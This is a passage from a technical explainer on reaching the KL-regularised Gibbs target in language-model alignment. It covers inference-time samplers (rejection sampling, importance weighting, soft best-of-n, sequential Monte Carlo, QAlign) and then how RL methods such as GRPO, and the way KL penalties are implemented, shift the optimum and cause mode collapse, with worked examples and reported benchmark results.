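$Z$ is the value of the empty prefix, and the values of the many longer prefixes are unknown sums too. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that the number of continuations grows exponentially with the remaining length, so sampling even one token exactly takes too much computation.

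We could instead complete a prefix many times and average $e^{\alpha r}$, but rare completions can dominate the average. Suppose $\alpha = 1$, one completion in a million earns a reward of 20, and the rest earn 0. The true average is about 486, but a thousand sampled completions would almost certainly all earn 0, giving an estimate of 1.

### What the targets favour in unfinished text

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to begin with either of two prefixes. Prefix 1 always leads to a reward of 2. Prefix 2 leads to a reward of 3 with probability 0.1 and to 0 otherwise. A search for the argmax target should choose prefix 2, because only it can lead to a reward of 3. For the Gibbs target at $\alpha = 1$, the values are $e^2 \approx 7.39$ for prefix 1 and $0.1e^3 + 0.9 \approx 2.91$ for prefix 2, so prefix 1 gets a probability of about 72%.

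Taking the logarithm of $V$ and dividing by $\alpha$ converts these values back into units of reward, giving 2 for prefix 1 and 1.07 for prefix 2. The continuations of prefix 2 have an average reward of 0.3 and a maximum of 3. Its converted value approaches the average as $\alpha$ goes to zero and the maximum as $\alpha$ grows. Prefix 2 becomes more likely than prefix 1 once $\alpha$ exceeds about 2.29.

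A score for unfinished text can therefore work well for one target and badly for a method aimed at the other. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which this mismatch makes a sampler better than a maximiser at maximising reward. In the 20-token version, each token is 0 or 1, and the reference model makes all sequences equally likely. A sequence gets a reward of 1 if it starts with 0 and its last ten tokens are all 0, 1/2 if it starts with 1, and 0 otherwise. The paper sets $\alpha = 18 \ln 2 \approx 12.5$.

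Halfway through, every prefix starting with 1 has a value of 512, and every prefix starting with 0 has a value of about 257. A beam search that ranks prefixes by these exact values and keeps at most 512 of them discards all those starting with 0 and ends with a reward of 1/2. A Gibbs sampler starts with 0 about a third of the time and then nearly always earns the full reward, so its expected reward is about 2/3.

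Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that the maximiser does better in other cases. In this example, the beam search fails because it looks for a maximum using values that average over continuations. A search that ranked prefixes by the best reward still achievable would get a reward of 1, even if it kept only one prefix.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling produces exact Gibbs samples from finished responses alone:

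1. Draw a response $y$ from the reference model.
2. Accept it with probability $e^{\alpha (r(y) - r_{\max})}$.
3. If it fails, discard it and start again.

The chance of drawing and accepting $y$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\alpha r(y)}$, so the first accepted response is a sample from the Gibbs target. In the four-response example at $\alpha = 1$, the method accepts D every time it is drawn, C 37% of the time, B 14% and A 5%. It accepts about 17% of draws overall, so it needs 5.86 draws on average to produce one accepted response.

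This average is also the largest factor by which the Gibbs target raises the probability of any response:

$$C_{\text{seq}} = \max_y \frac{\pi_\alpha(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{e^{\alpha r_{\max}}}{Z}$$

Rohatgi and colleagues call it the sequence-level coverage coefficient. It rises with $\alpha$ towards $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(S^*)$, which is 20 in the example. If the reference model produces a top-scoring response only once in a million draws, drawing one sample under strong reweighting can take nearly a million draws.

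The method also requires $r_{\max}$, or at least an upper bound on the reward. A loose bound still gives exact samples but takes more draws. Using 5 instead of 3 in the example would raise the average to about 43 draws. If the bound is too low, the method always accepts responses whose reward exceeds it, and the output no longer follows the Gibbs target.

Applying the same idea to one token at a time can take much less computation if we know $V$. The amount then depends on $C_{\text{act}}$, the largest factor by which the Gibbs target raises the probability of any single next token. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, the reference model chooses each from two equally likely options, and only one complete sequence passes a check. Finding that sequence would take about $10^{30}$ draws on average if we sampled whole responses, but only about 200 proposals, two per token, if we sampled token by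 token.

In practice $V$ has to be learned, and small errors can accumulate over a long response. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the target is uniform over sequences of the letters $a$ and $b$, but the estimated value is slightly too high whenever a prefix ends in $a$. With a 10% error and 1,000 letters, the sampler would write about 524 $a$'s on average instead of 500, a shift of one and a half standard deviations.

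The VGB algorithm sometimes deletes the latest token instead of adding another. It uses the estimated values and the reference model's probabilities to set the chance of each move. In the long run, its finished responses follow the exact target even if the values for unfinished text are wrong, as long as the values for finished responses are correct.

A single upper bound for all prefixes leads to many rejections, because the true value for most prefixes is far below it. In *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) instead learn a separate bound for each prefix and allow the true value to exceed it occasionally, which makes the samples slightly inexact. They tested the method on LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which refines a whole text over several steps. With a fixed prompt, the results were comparable to best-of-n with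 20–40% fewer queries to the model.

### Importance weighting and voting

Rejection sampling discards most of its draws. Importance weighting keeps all of them and gives the $i$-th draw the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\alpha r(y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\alpha r(y_j)}}$$

Weighted averages over the draws then estimate averages under the Gibbs target. Their denominator, divided by $n$, estimates $Z$, so we don't need to know $Z$ beforehand.

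Weighted majority voting is a special case for questions with a definite final answer. For each answer, it adds up the weights of the responses that give it, then returns the answer with the largest total. Suppose eight responses to a mathematics problem give three different answers, and $\alpha = 1$.

| Final answer | Responses | Reward of each | Total of $e^{r}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 0 | 4.00 |
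| 15 | 3 | 1 | 8.15 |
| 18 | 1 | 2 | 7.39 |

Ordinary majority voting returns 12, best-of-n returns 18, and weighted voting returns 15. Weighted voting estimates the most probable final answer under the Gibbs target, adding up the probability of every response that gives that answer. This answer can differ from the one in the highest-reward response.

The weights reduce the information in a sample. As a standard approximation, $n$ weighted draws are worth about

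$$n \Big/ \sum_y \frac{\pi_\alpha(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

independent draws from the Gibbs target. The divisor is the average of $\pi_\alpha/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ under the target, whereas rejection sampling pays for the maximum of the same ratio. In the four-response example the divisor is about 2.64, so 100 weighted draws are worth about 38. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, the divisor is $e^{\alpha^2\sigma^2}$. It is about 2.7 when $\alpha\sigma = 1$ and about 8,100 when $\alpha\sigma = 3$. Faria and Smith note the underlying weakness, which is that every draw still comes from the reference model. Weighting cannot steer generation towards good responses that the model rarely writes.

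### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n returns one response instead of an average by picking one of the $n$ draws at random, with probabilities proportional to their importance weights. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) explains that the method samples from the reference model when $n = 1$ and approaches ordinary best-of-n as $\alpha$ grows with $n$ fixed. As $n$ grows with $\alpha$ fixed, it converges to the Gibbs target.

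Let $\pi_{n,\alpha}$ be its output distribution. The paper proves that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\alpha \,\Vert\, \pi_{n,\alpha}) \le \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\chi^2}{n}\right)$$

where $\chi^2$ is the variance of $e^{\alpha r}$ under the reference model divided by its squared mean. This is the importance-weighting divisor minus one, or about 1.64 in the four-response example. With 100 draws the bound is 0.016 nats.

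With $n$ draws and rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most $\sinh^2(\alpha/2)/n$. By this bound, 28 draws guarantee a divergence of at most 0.01 nats at $\alpha = 1$, but about 550,000 are needed at $\alpha = 10$. More draws are needed at large $\alpha$ because they must cover the responses the target favours, and a sampler can return only what it has drawn. When $\alpha$ is large enough for the Gibbs target to concentrate on one response $y^*$, $n$ must exceed $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^*)$, according to the paper.

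Direct calculation shows that, with finitely many responses, the divergence eventually falls in proportion to $1/n^2$. This contradicts the paper's further claim that no rate better than $1/n$ is possible in general, and it means the published bound is conservative. For example, with two equally likely responses, rewards of 0 and 1, and $\alpha = 1$, going from two draws to four reduces the divergence from 0.030 to 0.007 nats.

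Adding noise to the scores gives still faster convergence. *ExpBoN* (Liu, Wan and Gündüz, 2026) adds an independent exponential random number with mean 1 to each response's $\alpha r$ and returns the response with the highest total. A total reaches $\alpha r_{\max}$ with probability $e^{\alpha(r - r_{\max})}$, which is the acceptance probability in rejection sampling. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, the excess of a total that passes this level does not depend on the response's reward. The returned response is therefore an exact Gibbs sample if any total passes the level.

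The chance that no draw passes is $(1 - 1/C_{\text{seq}})^n$, which shrinks exponentially with $n$. In the four-response example, the output is an exact Gibbs sample at least 85% of the time with ten draws and 99% with 25. Unlike rejection sampling, this method does not require $r_{\max}$. In a separate three-response test with ten draws, Liu and colleagues calculated a divergence of 0.0004 nats from the Gibbs target, compared with 0.006 for soft best-of-n.

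### Best-of-Poisson

Khalaf and colleagues approximate the Gibbs target by making the number of sampled responses random. Their method, Best-of-Poisson, draws $k$ from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, generates $k + 1$ responses, and returns the one with the highest reward. The extra response ensures there is one to return when $k = 0$.

The analysis assumes that rewards under the reference model are uniform between 0 and 1. Best-of-n then has reward density $n u^{n-1}$, and averaging this over the random number of draws gives

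$$q_\mu(u) = (\mu u + 1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}$$

The exponential factor has the Gibbs form, and the factor $\mu u + 1$ changes slowly in comparison. Khalaf and colleagues compared this distribution with the Gibbs target that has the same expected reward. For every $\mu$, Best-of-Poisson was at most 0.007 nats further from the reference model than the Gibbs target was. Because the expected rewards match, this gap is also the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson from the Gibbs target.

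Best-of-Poisson saves little computation over rejection sampling. With $\mu = 5$, it uses six draws on average, while rejection sampling would need about 6.2 to sample the matching Gibbs target exactly. Best-of-Poisson is more convenient, though, because it only has to compare rewards and needs no upper bound on them.

Khalaf and colleagues say that assuming uniform rewards loses little generality, because one can replace each reward with its percentile under the reference model. But this replacement changes the target. Like best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson depends only on how responses rank, so for other reward distributions it approximates $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{cF(y)}$, where $F(y)$ is the percentile of the reward of $y$. This policy has the best win rate for its KL divergence, but it can be far from the Gibbs target for the original reward.

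### Sequential Monte Carlo

All of these methods except token-level rejection wait for finished responses before using the reward. Sequential Monte Carlo works on many unfinished responses, called particles, at the same time. It uses an estimate $\hat{V}$ of the prefix value, often from a process reward model, which scores partial responses. Each round has three steps:

1. Extend every particle with a token or a longer block sampled from the reference model.
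2. Give each particle the weight $\hat{V}(\text{new prefix})/\hat{V}(\text{old prefix})$.
3. Draw a new set of particles in proportion to these weights, so that promising prefixes get copied and poor ones tend to disappear.

In the two-prefix example with exact values at $\alpha = 1$, about 72% of the particles would continue from prefix 1 after the first round. At the end, the method returns one of the finished responses.

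The value of a finished response is the true factor $e^{\alpha r(y)}$. When we multiply the weights along a response, the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving only $e^{\alpha r(y)}$ and a constant. This is why, as *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains, a better prefix score reduces the variance of the weights but doesn't change the target. But with too few particles, a poor score can remove every good prefix before the final reward can correct the error.

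Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, bound the error for $N$ particles and $H$ rounds. They measure it by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of responses. It is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{act}}}{N}}\left(H + \sum_{h=1}^{H-1} \sqrt{\chi^2_h}\right)$$

where $\chi^2_h$ measures how far the estimated target for prefixes of length $h$ is from the correct one. The cost depends on coverage at each step, which can be exponentially better than coverage of whole responses. The guarantee still requires many particles. With 20 rounds, $C_{\text{act}} = 2$ and perfect values, an error of at most 0.1 takes 80,000 particles.

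Resampling itself accounts for some of this compute. Golowich and colleagues show that even with perfect values, the method can need on the order of $\sqrt{H}$ particles, whereas token-level sampling would need only one. They propose a variant with rejection steps that avoids this problem.

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, examine how accurate the values must be. They measure this accuracy by the Bellman error, which compares a prefix's estimated value with the average estimate one step later. If this error is at most proportional to $1/T$ for a response of $T$ steps, the computation required grows polynomially with $T$. They also prove that it can grow exponentially without sufficiently accurate guidance.

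*Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (Oh, Kim and Lee, 2026) argues that, for image generators, rare rewards cause difficulty from the first step. The number of particles needed can grow exponentially with the KL divergence between the starting distribution and the target. If few starting points lead to high rewards, later resampling has few good particles to select.

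Golowich and colleagues also compared sequential Monte Carlo with best-of-n on Math500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. They ran each method 100 times per problem, with 32 particles or draws per run, and sequential Monte Carlo was more accurate on most problems. But accuracy did not increase as the estimated prefix distributions got closer to the correct ones, and was often higher when they were further away. The results therefore show that sequential Monte Carlo helps find correct answers, but not that it does so by sampling accurately from its target.

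### QAlign

QAlign, the method that Faria and Smith introduced, uses neither a process reward model nor a population of particles. It starts with one response from the reference model and revises it repeatedly:

1. Choose a position in the current response $y$ uniformly at random.
2. Keep everything before that position and let the reference model write a new ending, which gives a candidate $y'$.
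3. Score the candidate and accept it with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y') - r(y)}{\beta}\right) \frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right\}$$

where $\beta = 1/\alpha$ and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. If the candidate fails, the current response stays in place for another step. At $\beta = 0.5$, a candidate of equal length that scores half a point lower has a 37% chance of acceptance. One that scores higher and is no longer always succeeds.

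This is an example of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which builds a chain of samples that converges to a chosen distribution. The general acceptance rule multiplies two ratios. The first is the target probability of the candidate divided by that of the current response, so $Z$ cancels. The second is the probability of proposing the current response from the candidate divided by the probability of proposing the candidate from the current response.

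The reference model's probabilities cancel as well. Both responses share a beginning, so the target ratio contains the probability of the new ending divided by that of the old one. The proposal ratio contains the inverse of this fraction, because the proposal samples endings from the reference model. Only the reward difference and the lengths remain. A longer response has more places to cut, so each is less likely to be chosen, and the length ratio corrects for this. Without it, the chain would oversample responses in proportion to their length.

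QAlign therefore only needs to continue a given text and score the result. It can run on a closed model through an API that allows this, even if the provider reveals neither weights nor token probabilities.

A new ending replaces half the response on average, so $T$ steps generate about half as many tokens as $T$ independent responses. However, the steps must run one after another, so the method is slower when hardware could generate many responses in parallel. Successive samples also share their openings. To replace a bad opening, a step must cut the response near its start and generate a complete alternative that scores well enough.

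QAlign's convergence guarantee also depends on coverage. For responses of fixed length $N$, a bound that counts only the steps that rewrite the whole response gives a convergence timescale of about $N \times C_{\text{seq}}$ steps, which is worse than rejection sampling. QAlign can be much faster when it can improve a good opening through partial rewrites, but it may also spend a long time near one kind of response. Oh and colleagues found this problem in image generation, where chains that made small changes often stayed near one partly successful layout. Their solution is to run chains at several values of $\alpha$ and let them exchange samples, so that chains with weaker reweighting can explore more widely.

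### From samples to one answer

A user usually wants one answer, and QAlign produces a long list of samples. Faria and Smith choose among them by minimum Bayes risk, which returns the response that agrees best with the others. For a list $\mathcal{S}$ and a measure of agreement $u$, the choice is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{y' \in \mathcal{S}} u(y, y')$$

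If $u$ is 1 when two final answers match and 0 otherwise, this is majority voting. For open-ended text, Faria and Smith use ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, as $u$. The final output is no longer a random sample from the Gibbs target. With enough samples, majority voting almost always returns the target's most probable final answer, so the varied samples are used to choose the answer but the user doesn't see that variety.

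In their main experiment, Faria and Smith used Tülu 3 8B, an open model with a published reward model. The reference model was the version before preference training. Each method used 1,024 samples per question. They chose $\beta = 0.5$ because it gave about 50% acceptance on 128 training problems, so they based the choice on how well the chain moved, not on which target gave the best answers. The table shows accuracy in percent.

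| | Best-of-n | Majority voting | Weighted voting | QAlign | Majority voting, DPO model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

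MATH500 and GSM8K test mathematics, TruthfulQA tests resistance to common misconceptions, and MMLU-Redux tests general knowledge. IFEval tests instruction-following. For its open-ended responses, "voting" means choosing by word overlap.

QAlign beats best-of-n by 13.6 points on average, but the two methods have different targets, and only QAlign combines its samples by voting. Majority voting on the reference model ignores the reward and still beats best-of-n by 8.8 points, so voting may account for much of QAlign's lead. Scoring single responses from the QAlign chain would have separated the effect of the target from the effect of voting.

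Weighted voting is a fairer baseline for testing the sampler because it shares QAlign's target and decision rule. QAlign beats it on all five benchmarks, by 5 points on MATH500 but only 0.3 on MMLU-Redux. The largest gap is on IFEval, where weighted voting does much worse than ordinary voting. QAlign leads the DPO model by 1.5 points on average because of its results on MATH500 and TruthfulQA. The DPO model is slightly ahead on the other three benchmarks.

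Faria and Smith also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward model trained for mathematics, generating up to 4,096 solutions per problem. On GSM8K, best-of-n had a lower error rate than QAlign for a while, but its error rate eventually rose while QAlign's continued to fall. On GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in such problems and adds irrelevant details, QAlign needed a large budget to match ordinary majority voting, which does not use the reward model.

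### Changing α without retraining

If a developer already has a model trained towards the Gibbs target at one $\alpha$, that model can help to reach others. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, start from the fact that $\pi_\alpha(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is proportional to $e^{\alpha r(y)}$. Raising this ratio to a power $\lambda$ multiplies $\alpha$ by $\lambda$:

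$$\pi_{\lambda\alpha}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left(\frac{\pi_\alpha(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

The formula gives the reference model at $\lambda = 0$, the trained model at $\lambda = 1$, and the target with $\alpha$ doubled at $\lambda = 2$. It needs no reward scores, but it again requires a sum over all responses. Liu and colleagues therefore apply it to each next token separately. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The method adds $\lambda$ times the trained model's logits to $1 - \lambda$ times the reference model's, and samples from the resulting probabilities.

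The token-level version is an approximation, and its error can be large. In the two-prefix example, starting from the exact Gibbs target at $\alpha = 1$ and setting $\lambda = 2$, the token-level method samples prefix 1 about 87% of the time, while the true Gibbs target at $\alpha = 2$ gives it a probability of only 57%. The approximation squares the average of $e^{r}$ over each prefix's continuations, whereas the correct calculation averages the squares, which gives more weight to prefix 2's rare high reward.

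Liu and colleagues found in experiments that realigned models behaved much like models retrained with the corresponding penalty. But in one example with a seven-billion-parameter Zephyr model, the text began to lose coherence at $\lambda = 10$. Running both models doubles the time and memory needed for generation, so Liu and colleagues suggest using the method to find a promising penalty weight and then retraining once at that value.

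## What reinforcement learning reaches in practice

The Gibbs target is the best policy for KL-regularised reinforcement learning, but a training run can end at a different policy for three reasons. The code may optimise a different objective, such as one with another kind of penalty. The updates may not follow the gradient of the intended objective. Optimisation may also stop or get stuck before it reaches the best policy. Trained models often show mode collapse, giving only one or a few of several good responses, and any of these problems could contribute to it. But a model that reaches the Gibbs target can also show mode collapse, because the target itself can be concentrated on very few responses.

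### Collapse at the Gibbs target

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare the probabilities of two responses under the Gibbs target. The normalising constant cancels, which leaves

$$\ln \frac{\pi_\alpha(y_1)}{\pi_\alpha(y_2)} = \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

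If the reference model makes two responses equally likely, their relative probability under the Gibbs target depends only on $\beta$ and the difference in reward. At $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a lead of 0.1 in reward makes the better response $e^{100}$ times as likely, or about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same lead makes it only 2.7 times as likely. A learned reward model rarely gives two responses the same score, so with a small $\beta$ the Gibbs target is very close to the argmax target.

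If two responses have equal rewards, the reward term is zero and the target keeps the reference model's ratio between them at every $\beta$. For example, if two proofs are both correct but the reference model writes one 99 times as often as the other, the Gibbs target does too. Weakening the penalty does not change this ratio, and neither would better exploration, because the ratio is part of the target.

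When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, $\beta$ decides which response is more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that chooses among 100 tokens. One peak has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of about −4.05, while the other has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of about −5.95. The two are equally likely when

$$\beta = \frac{1 - 0.75}{5.95 - 4.05} \approx 0.132$$

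At $\beta = 0.15$, the target makes the lower-reward peak about 1.3 times as likely as the higher-reward peak. At $\beta = 0.10$, the higher-reward peak is about 1.8 times as likely as the other, and at $\beta = 0.01$ it is about ten billion times as likely. The trained policies switched to favouring the higher-reward peak between 0.15 and 0.10, as the formula predicts. With three or more peaks, usually no single $\beta$ makes them all equally likely.

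GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that collapse can be the natural result of solving the training problem correctly. This is convincing when $\beta$ is small and rewards are unequal. When rewards are equal, the conclusion depends on how collapse is defined. They call a target "multimodal" only if all high-reward responses have high probability, so a policy that keeps the 99-to-1 ratio does not count as multimodal, even though it keeps all of the reference model's variety among correct proofs.

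### Changing the reward to change the target

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation or MARA, changes the rewards so that the Gibbs target treats all good responses equally. The developer chooses a threshold $\tau$ for a good response. Among the good responses in each training batch, the algorithm picks the one that is likeliest under the reference model as the anchor, $z$. It leaves rewards below $\tau$ alone and replaces the others with

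$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Putting this into the Gibbs formula cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so every good response gets the same weight as the anchor.

In the four-response example at $\beta = 0.1$, the ordinary Gibbs target gives D more than 99.9% of the probability. With MARA's threshold set to 2, both C and D count as good, and C is the anchor. C keeps its reward of 2, D's reward falls from 3 to 2.11, and the new target gives each of them almost exactly half. MARA produces this variety only by ignoring the difference in reward between C and D.

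For long text, weighting all passing responses equally could be a poor goal if training reached it. A uniform distribution over all token sequences that end in a correct answer would consist mostly of long nonsense, because most such sequences are badly written and there are many more long ones than short ones. The reference model's probabilities normally make such text unlikely, but MARA removes them from the target among passing responses. A real run samples from a policy that starts at the reference model and stops far short of this target, so the experiments matter more here than the exact optimum.

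In the first experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, for a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if it was correctly formatted. Across several values of $\beta$ and random seeds, all but one run with ordinary training ended up giving only one of the two answers. With MARA, many runs gave both answers about equally often and were correct as often as with ordinary training.

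This experiment supports the remedy better than it supports the diagnosis. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the reference model preferred, but some settled on 2. Since the rewards were equal, the Gibbs target favours 1 at every $\beta$. The runs that gave only 2 had moved away from that target, so something in the training process must have contributed to their collapse.

The second experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended user requests, with a reward model scoring the responses. The test used separate prompts and a different reward model. RLOO is a version of REINFORCE that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses in its group. GRPO is a related algorithm described below.

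| | Training reward | Test reward | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for test reward and 0.25 for the number of distinct answers, so the improvement is fairly clear for the forward-KL version and weak for the reverse-KL version. Every method lowered semantic diversity, which measures how much the responses differ in meaning.

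The third experiment added MARA to REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method for designing drug molecules. Across two tasks and two quality thresholds, the combination found 4% to 12% more unique high-reward molecules than REINVENT alone. With five runs per setting, these gains were often no larger than the variation between runs. Broader measures of chemical diversity, which MARA does not target, changed little.

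### A forward-KL penalty has a different optimum

Another proposed fix for collapse is to swap the two distributions in the KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the common distinction between "mode seeking" reverse KL and "mass covering" forward KL matters only when a model cannot match its target.

Changing the penalty also changes the target. With the objective $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\Vert\, \pi)$, moving a little probability between responses can bring no gain at the optimum, so $r(y) + \beta \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$ must equal the same constant $\Lambda$ for every response. Rearranging gives

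$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is above the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to one. This assumes that the reference model can produce a top-scoring response. In the four-response example, $\Lambda \approx 3.09$ at $\beta = 1$.

| | Reverse KL, β = 1 | Forward KL, β = 1 | Reverse KL, β = 0.1 | Forward KL, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
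| A | 0.146 | 0.162 | 0.000 | 0.017 |
| B | 0.238 | 0.144 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| C | 0.323 | 0.138 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| D | 0.293 | 0.557 | 1.000 | 0.953 |

The forward-KL optimum also concentrates on D as $\beta$ shrinks. It keeps more probability on the other responses, because its weights are proportional to $1/(\Lambda - r)$ rather than exponential in the reward, but it hardly distinguishes good alternatives from bad ones. At $\beta = 0.1$, the worst response, A, is slightly more likely than the second-best, C. Since the denominator depends only on the reward, equally good responses again keep the probability ratio they have in the reference model.

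GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that following the gradient of this objective is not, in general, the same as minimising the forward KL from any fixed target. Optimising this objective therefore differs from choosing a target first and then fitting a model to samples from it, which does minimise a forward KL.

### What GRPO optimises

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, is the algorithm that DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ responses and converts their rewards into advantages:

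$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

It then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, and limits how much each update can change the policy. A KL penalty, computed from the same samples, pulls the policy towards the reference model.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, describes this as precisely the KL-regularised objective. But Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out the policies at which GRPO has no reason to change further, ignoring the limit on update size, and these do not have the Gibbs form. They satisfy

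$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1 - x(y)}$$

where $x(y)$ is the response's expected advantage, measured relative to the policy's average and divided by $\beta$.

One reason GRPO does not reach the Gibbs target is its KL penalty. The penalty formula correctly estimates the reverse KL when the samples come from the current policy, but differentiating it gives the gradient of the forward KL. Using this gradient replaces the exponential in the Gibbs target with $1/(1-x)$, the same shape as in the forward-KL optimum. (Vojnovic and Yun use the names "forward" and "reverse" the other way round.)

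The other cause is dividing by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the rewards. Suppose a prompt has one better and one worse answer, and the reference model gives the better one with probability $q$. For large groups, the stationary probability of the better answer is

$$\pi(\text{better}) = \frac{1 + 2\beta^2 q + \sqrt{1 + 4\beta^2 q(1-q)}}{2(1+\beta^2)}$$

This result does not depend on the size of the reward gap. At $\beta = 0.04$, which Vojnovic and Yun cite as the default in a widely used training library, the better answer gets a probability of at least 99.8% for any $q$ above zero. The Gibbs target depends heavily on the gap. If $q$ is 1% and the better answer has a reward 0.1 higher, the Gibbs target at the same $\beta$ gives that answer a probability of about 11%.

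The division also weakens the penalty as training progresses, because the effective penalty weight is $\beta\sigma$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the policy's rewards shrinks as the policy becomes more consistent. Vojnovic and Yun show that correcting the penalty's gradient and omitting the division would restore the usual KL-regularised objective.

Neither change explains why a model trained with GRPO would stop giving some correct answers and give others instead. With a pass-or-fail reward, all correct answers have the same expected advantage, so the stationary policy multiplies their reference probabilities by the same factor.

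### When the gradient does not match the penalty

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested how the way programmers implement a KL penalty affects training. Training code estimates the divergence from sampled tokens, and the two common estimators are

$$k_1 = \ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad k_3 = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1 - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}$$

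where the probabilities are those of the sampled token. Both have the right average, and $k_3$ usually varies less from sample to sample.

Training, however, uses the gradient, which has two parts. Changing the model changes the estimate for a given response, and it also changes how often that response occurs. Subtracting the estimate from the reward captures only the second part, while adding it to the loss captures only the first. For $k_1$, the first part averages to zero, so subtracting $k_1$ from the reward gives the correct gradient, and adding it to the loss contributes only noise.

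Shah and colleagues used each combination to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, with samples from the current policy.

| Estimator | Place in the code | Expected gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| $k_1$ | Loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| $k_3$ | Reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
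| $k_3$ | Loss | Forward KL for each token | Stable |

"Collapse" here means a sharp fall in accuracy on test problems, which is different from a loss of variety among correct answers. The last row is the usual choice in GRPO. Training with it is steady but optimises a different objective.

Using the correct gradient gave better models than putting $k_3$ in the loss. At $\beta = 0.05$, the Qwen model showed relative gains of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. The Llama model's gains were 16% and 4%. These results favour implementing the penalty correctly but not making it strong, because smaller values of $\beta$ gave higher accuracy.

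Large training runs often save time by generating responses with a slightly outdated copy of the policy. This biases the gradients of all four combinations. In tests with copies that were 5 to 20 updates old, $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss still kept training stable, while runs without a penalty became unstable. A penalty can therefore help stabilise training even when the developer is not aiming for the Gibbs target.

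### Pass-or-fail rewards with little or no penalty

Reasoning models often learn from rewards of 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. DeepSeek used a KL penalty for R1, but Dymetman notes that some later work, including the training recipe DAPO, leaves it out on the grounds that the penalty holds back long chains of reasoning.

Without a KL penalty, any distribution over correct responses is optimal, so the training process determines which one the policy reaches. Adding a penalty with any coefficient $\beta > 0$ makes the optimum unique, and this optimum approaches the reference model conditioned on correctness as $\beta$ approaches zero.

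For pass-or-fail rewards, $\beta$ determines the target's pass rate. If the reference model passes a prompt with probability $p$, the Gibbs target passes it with probability

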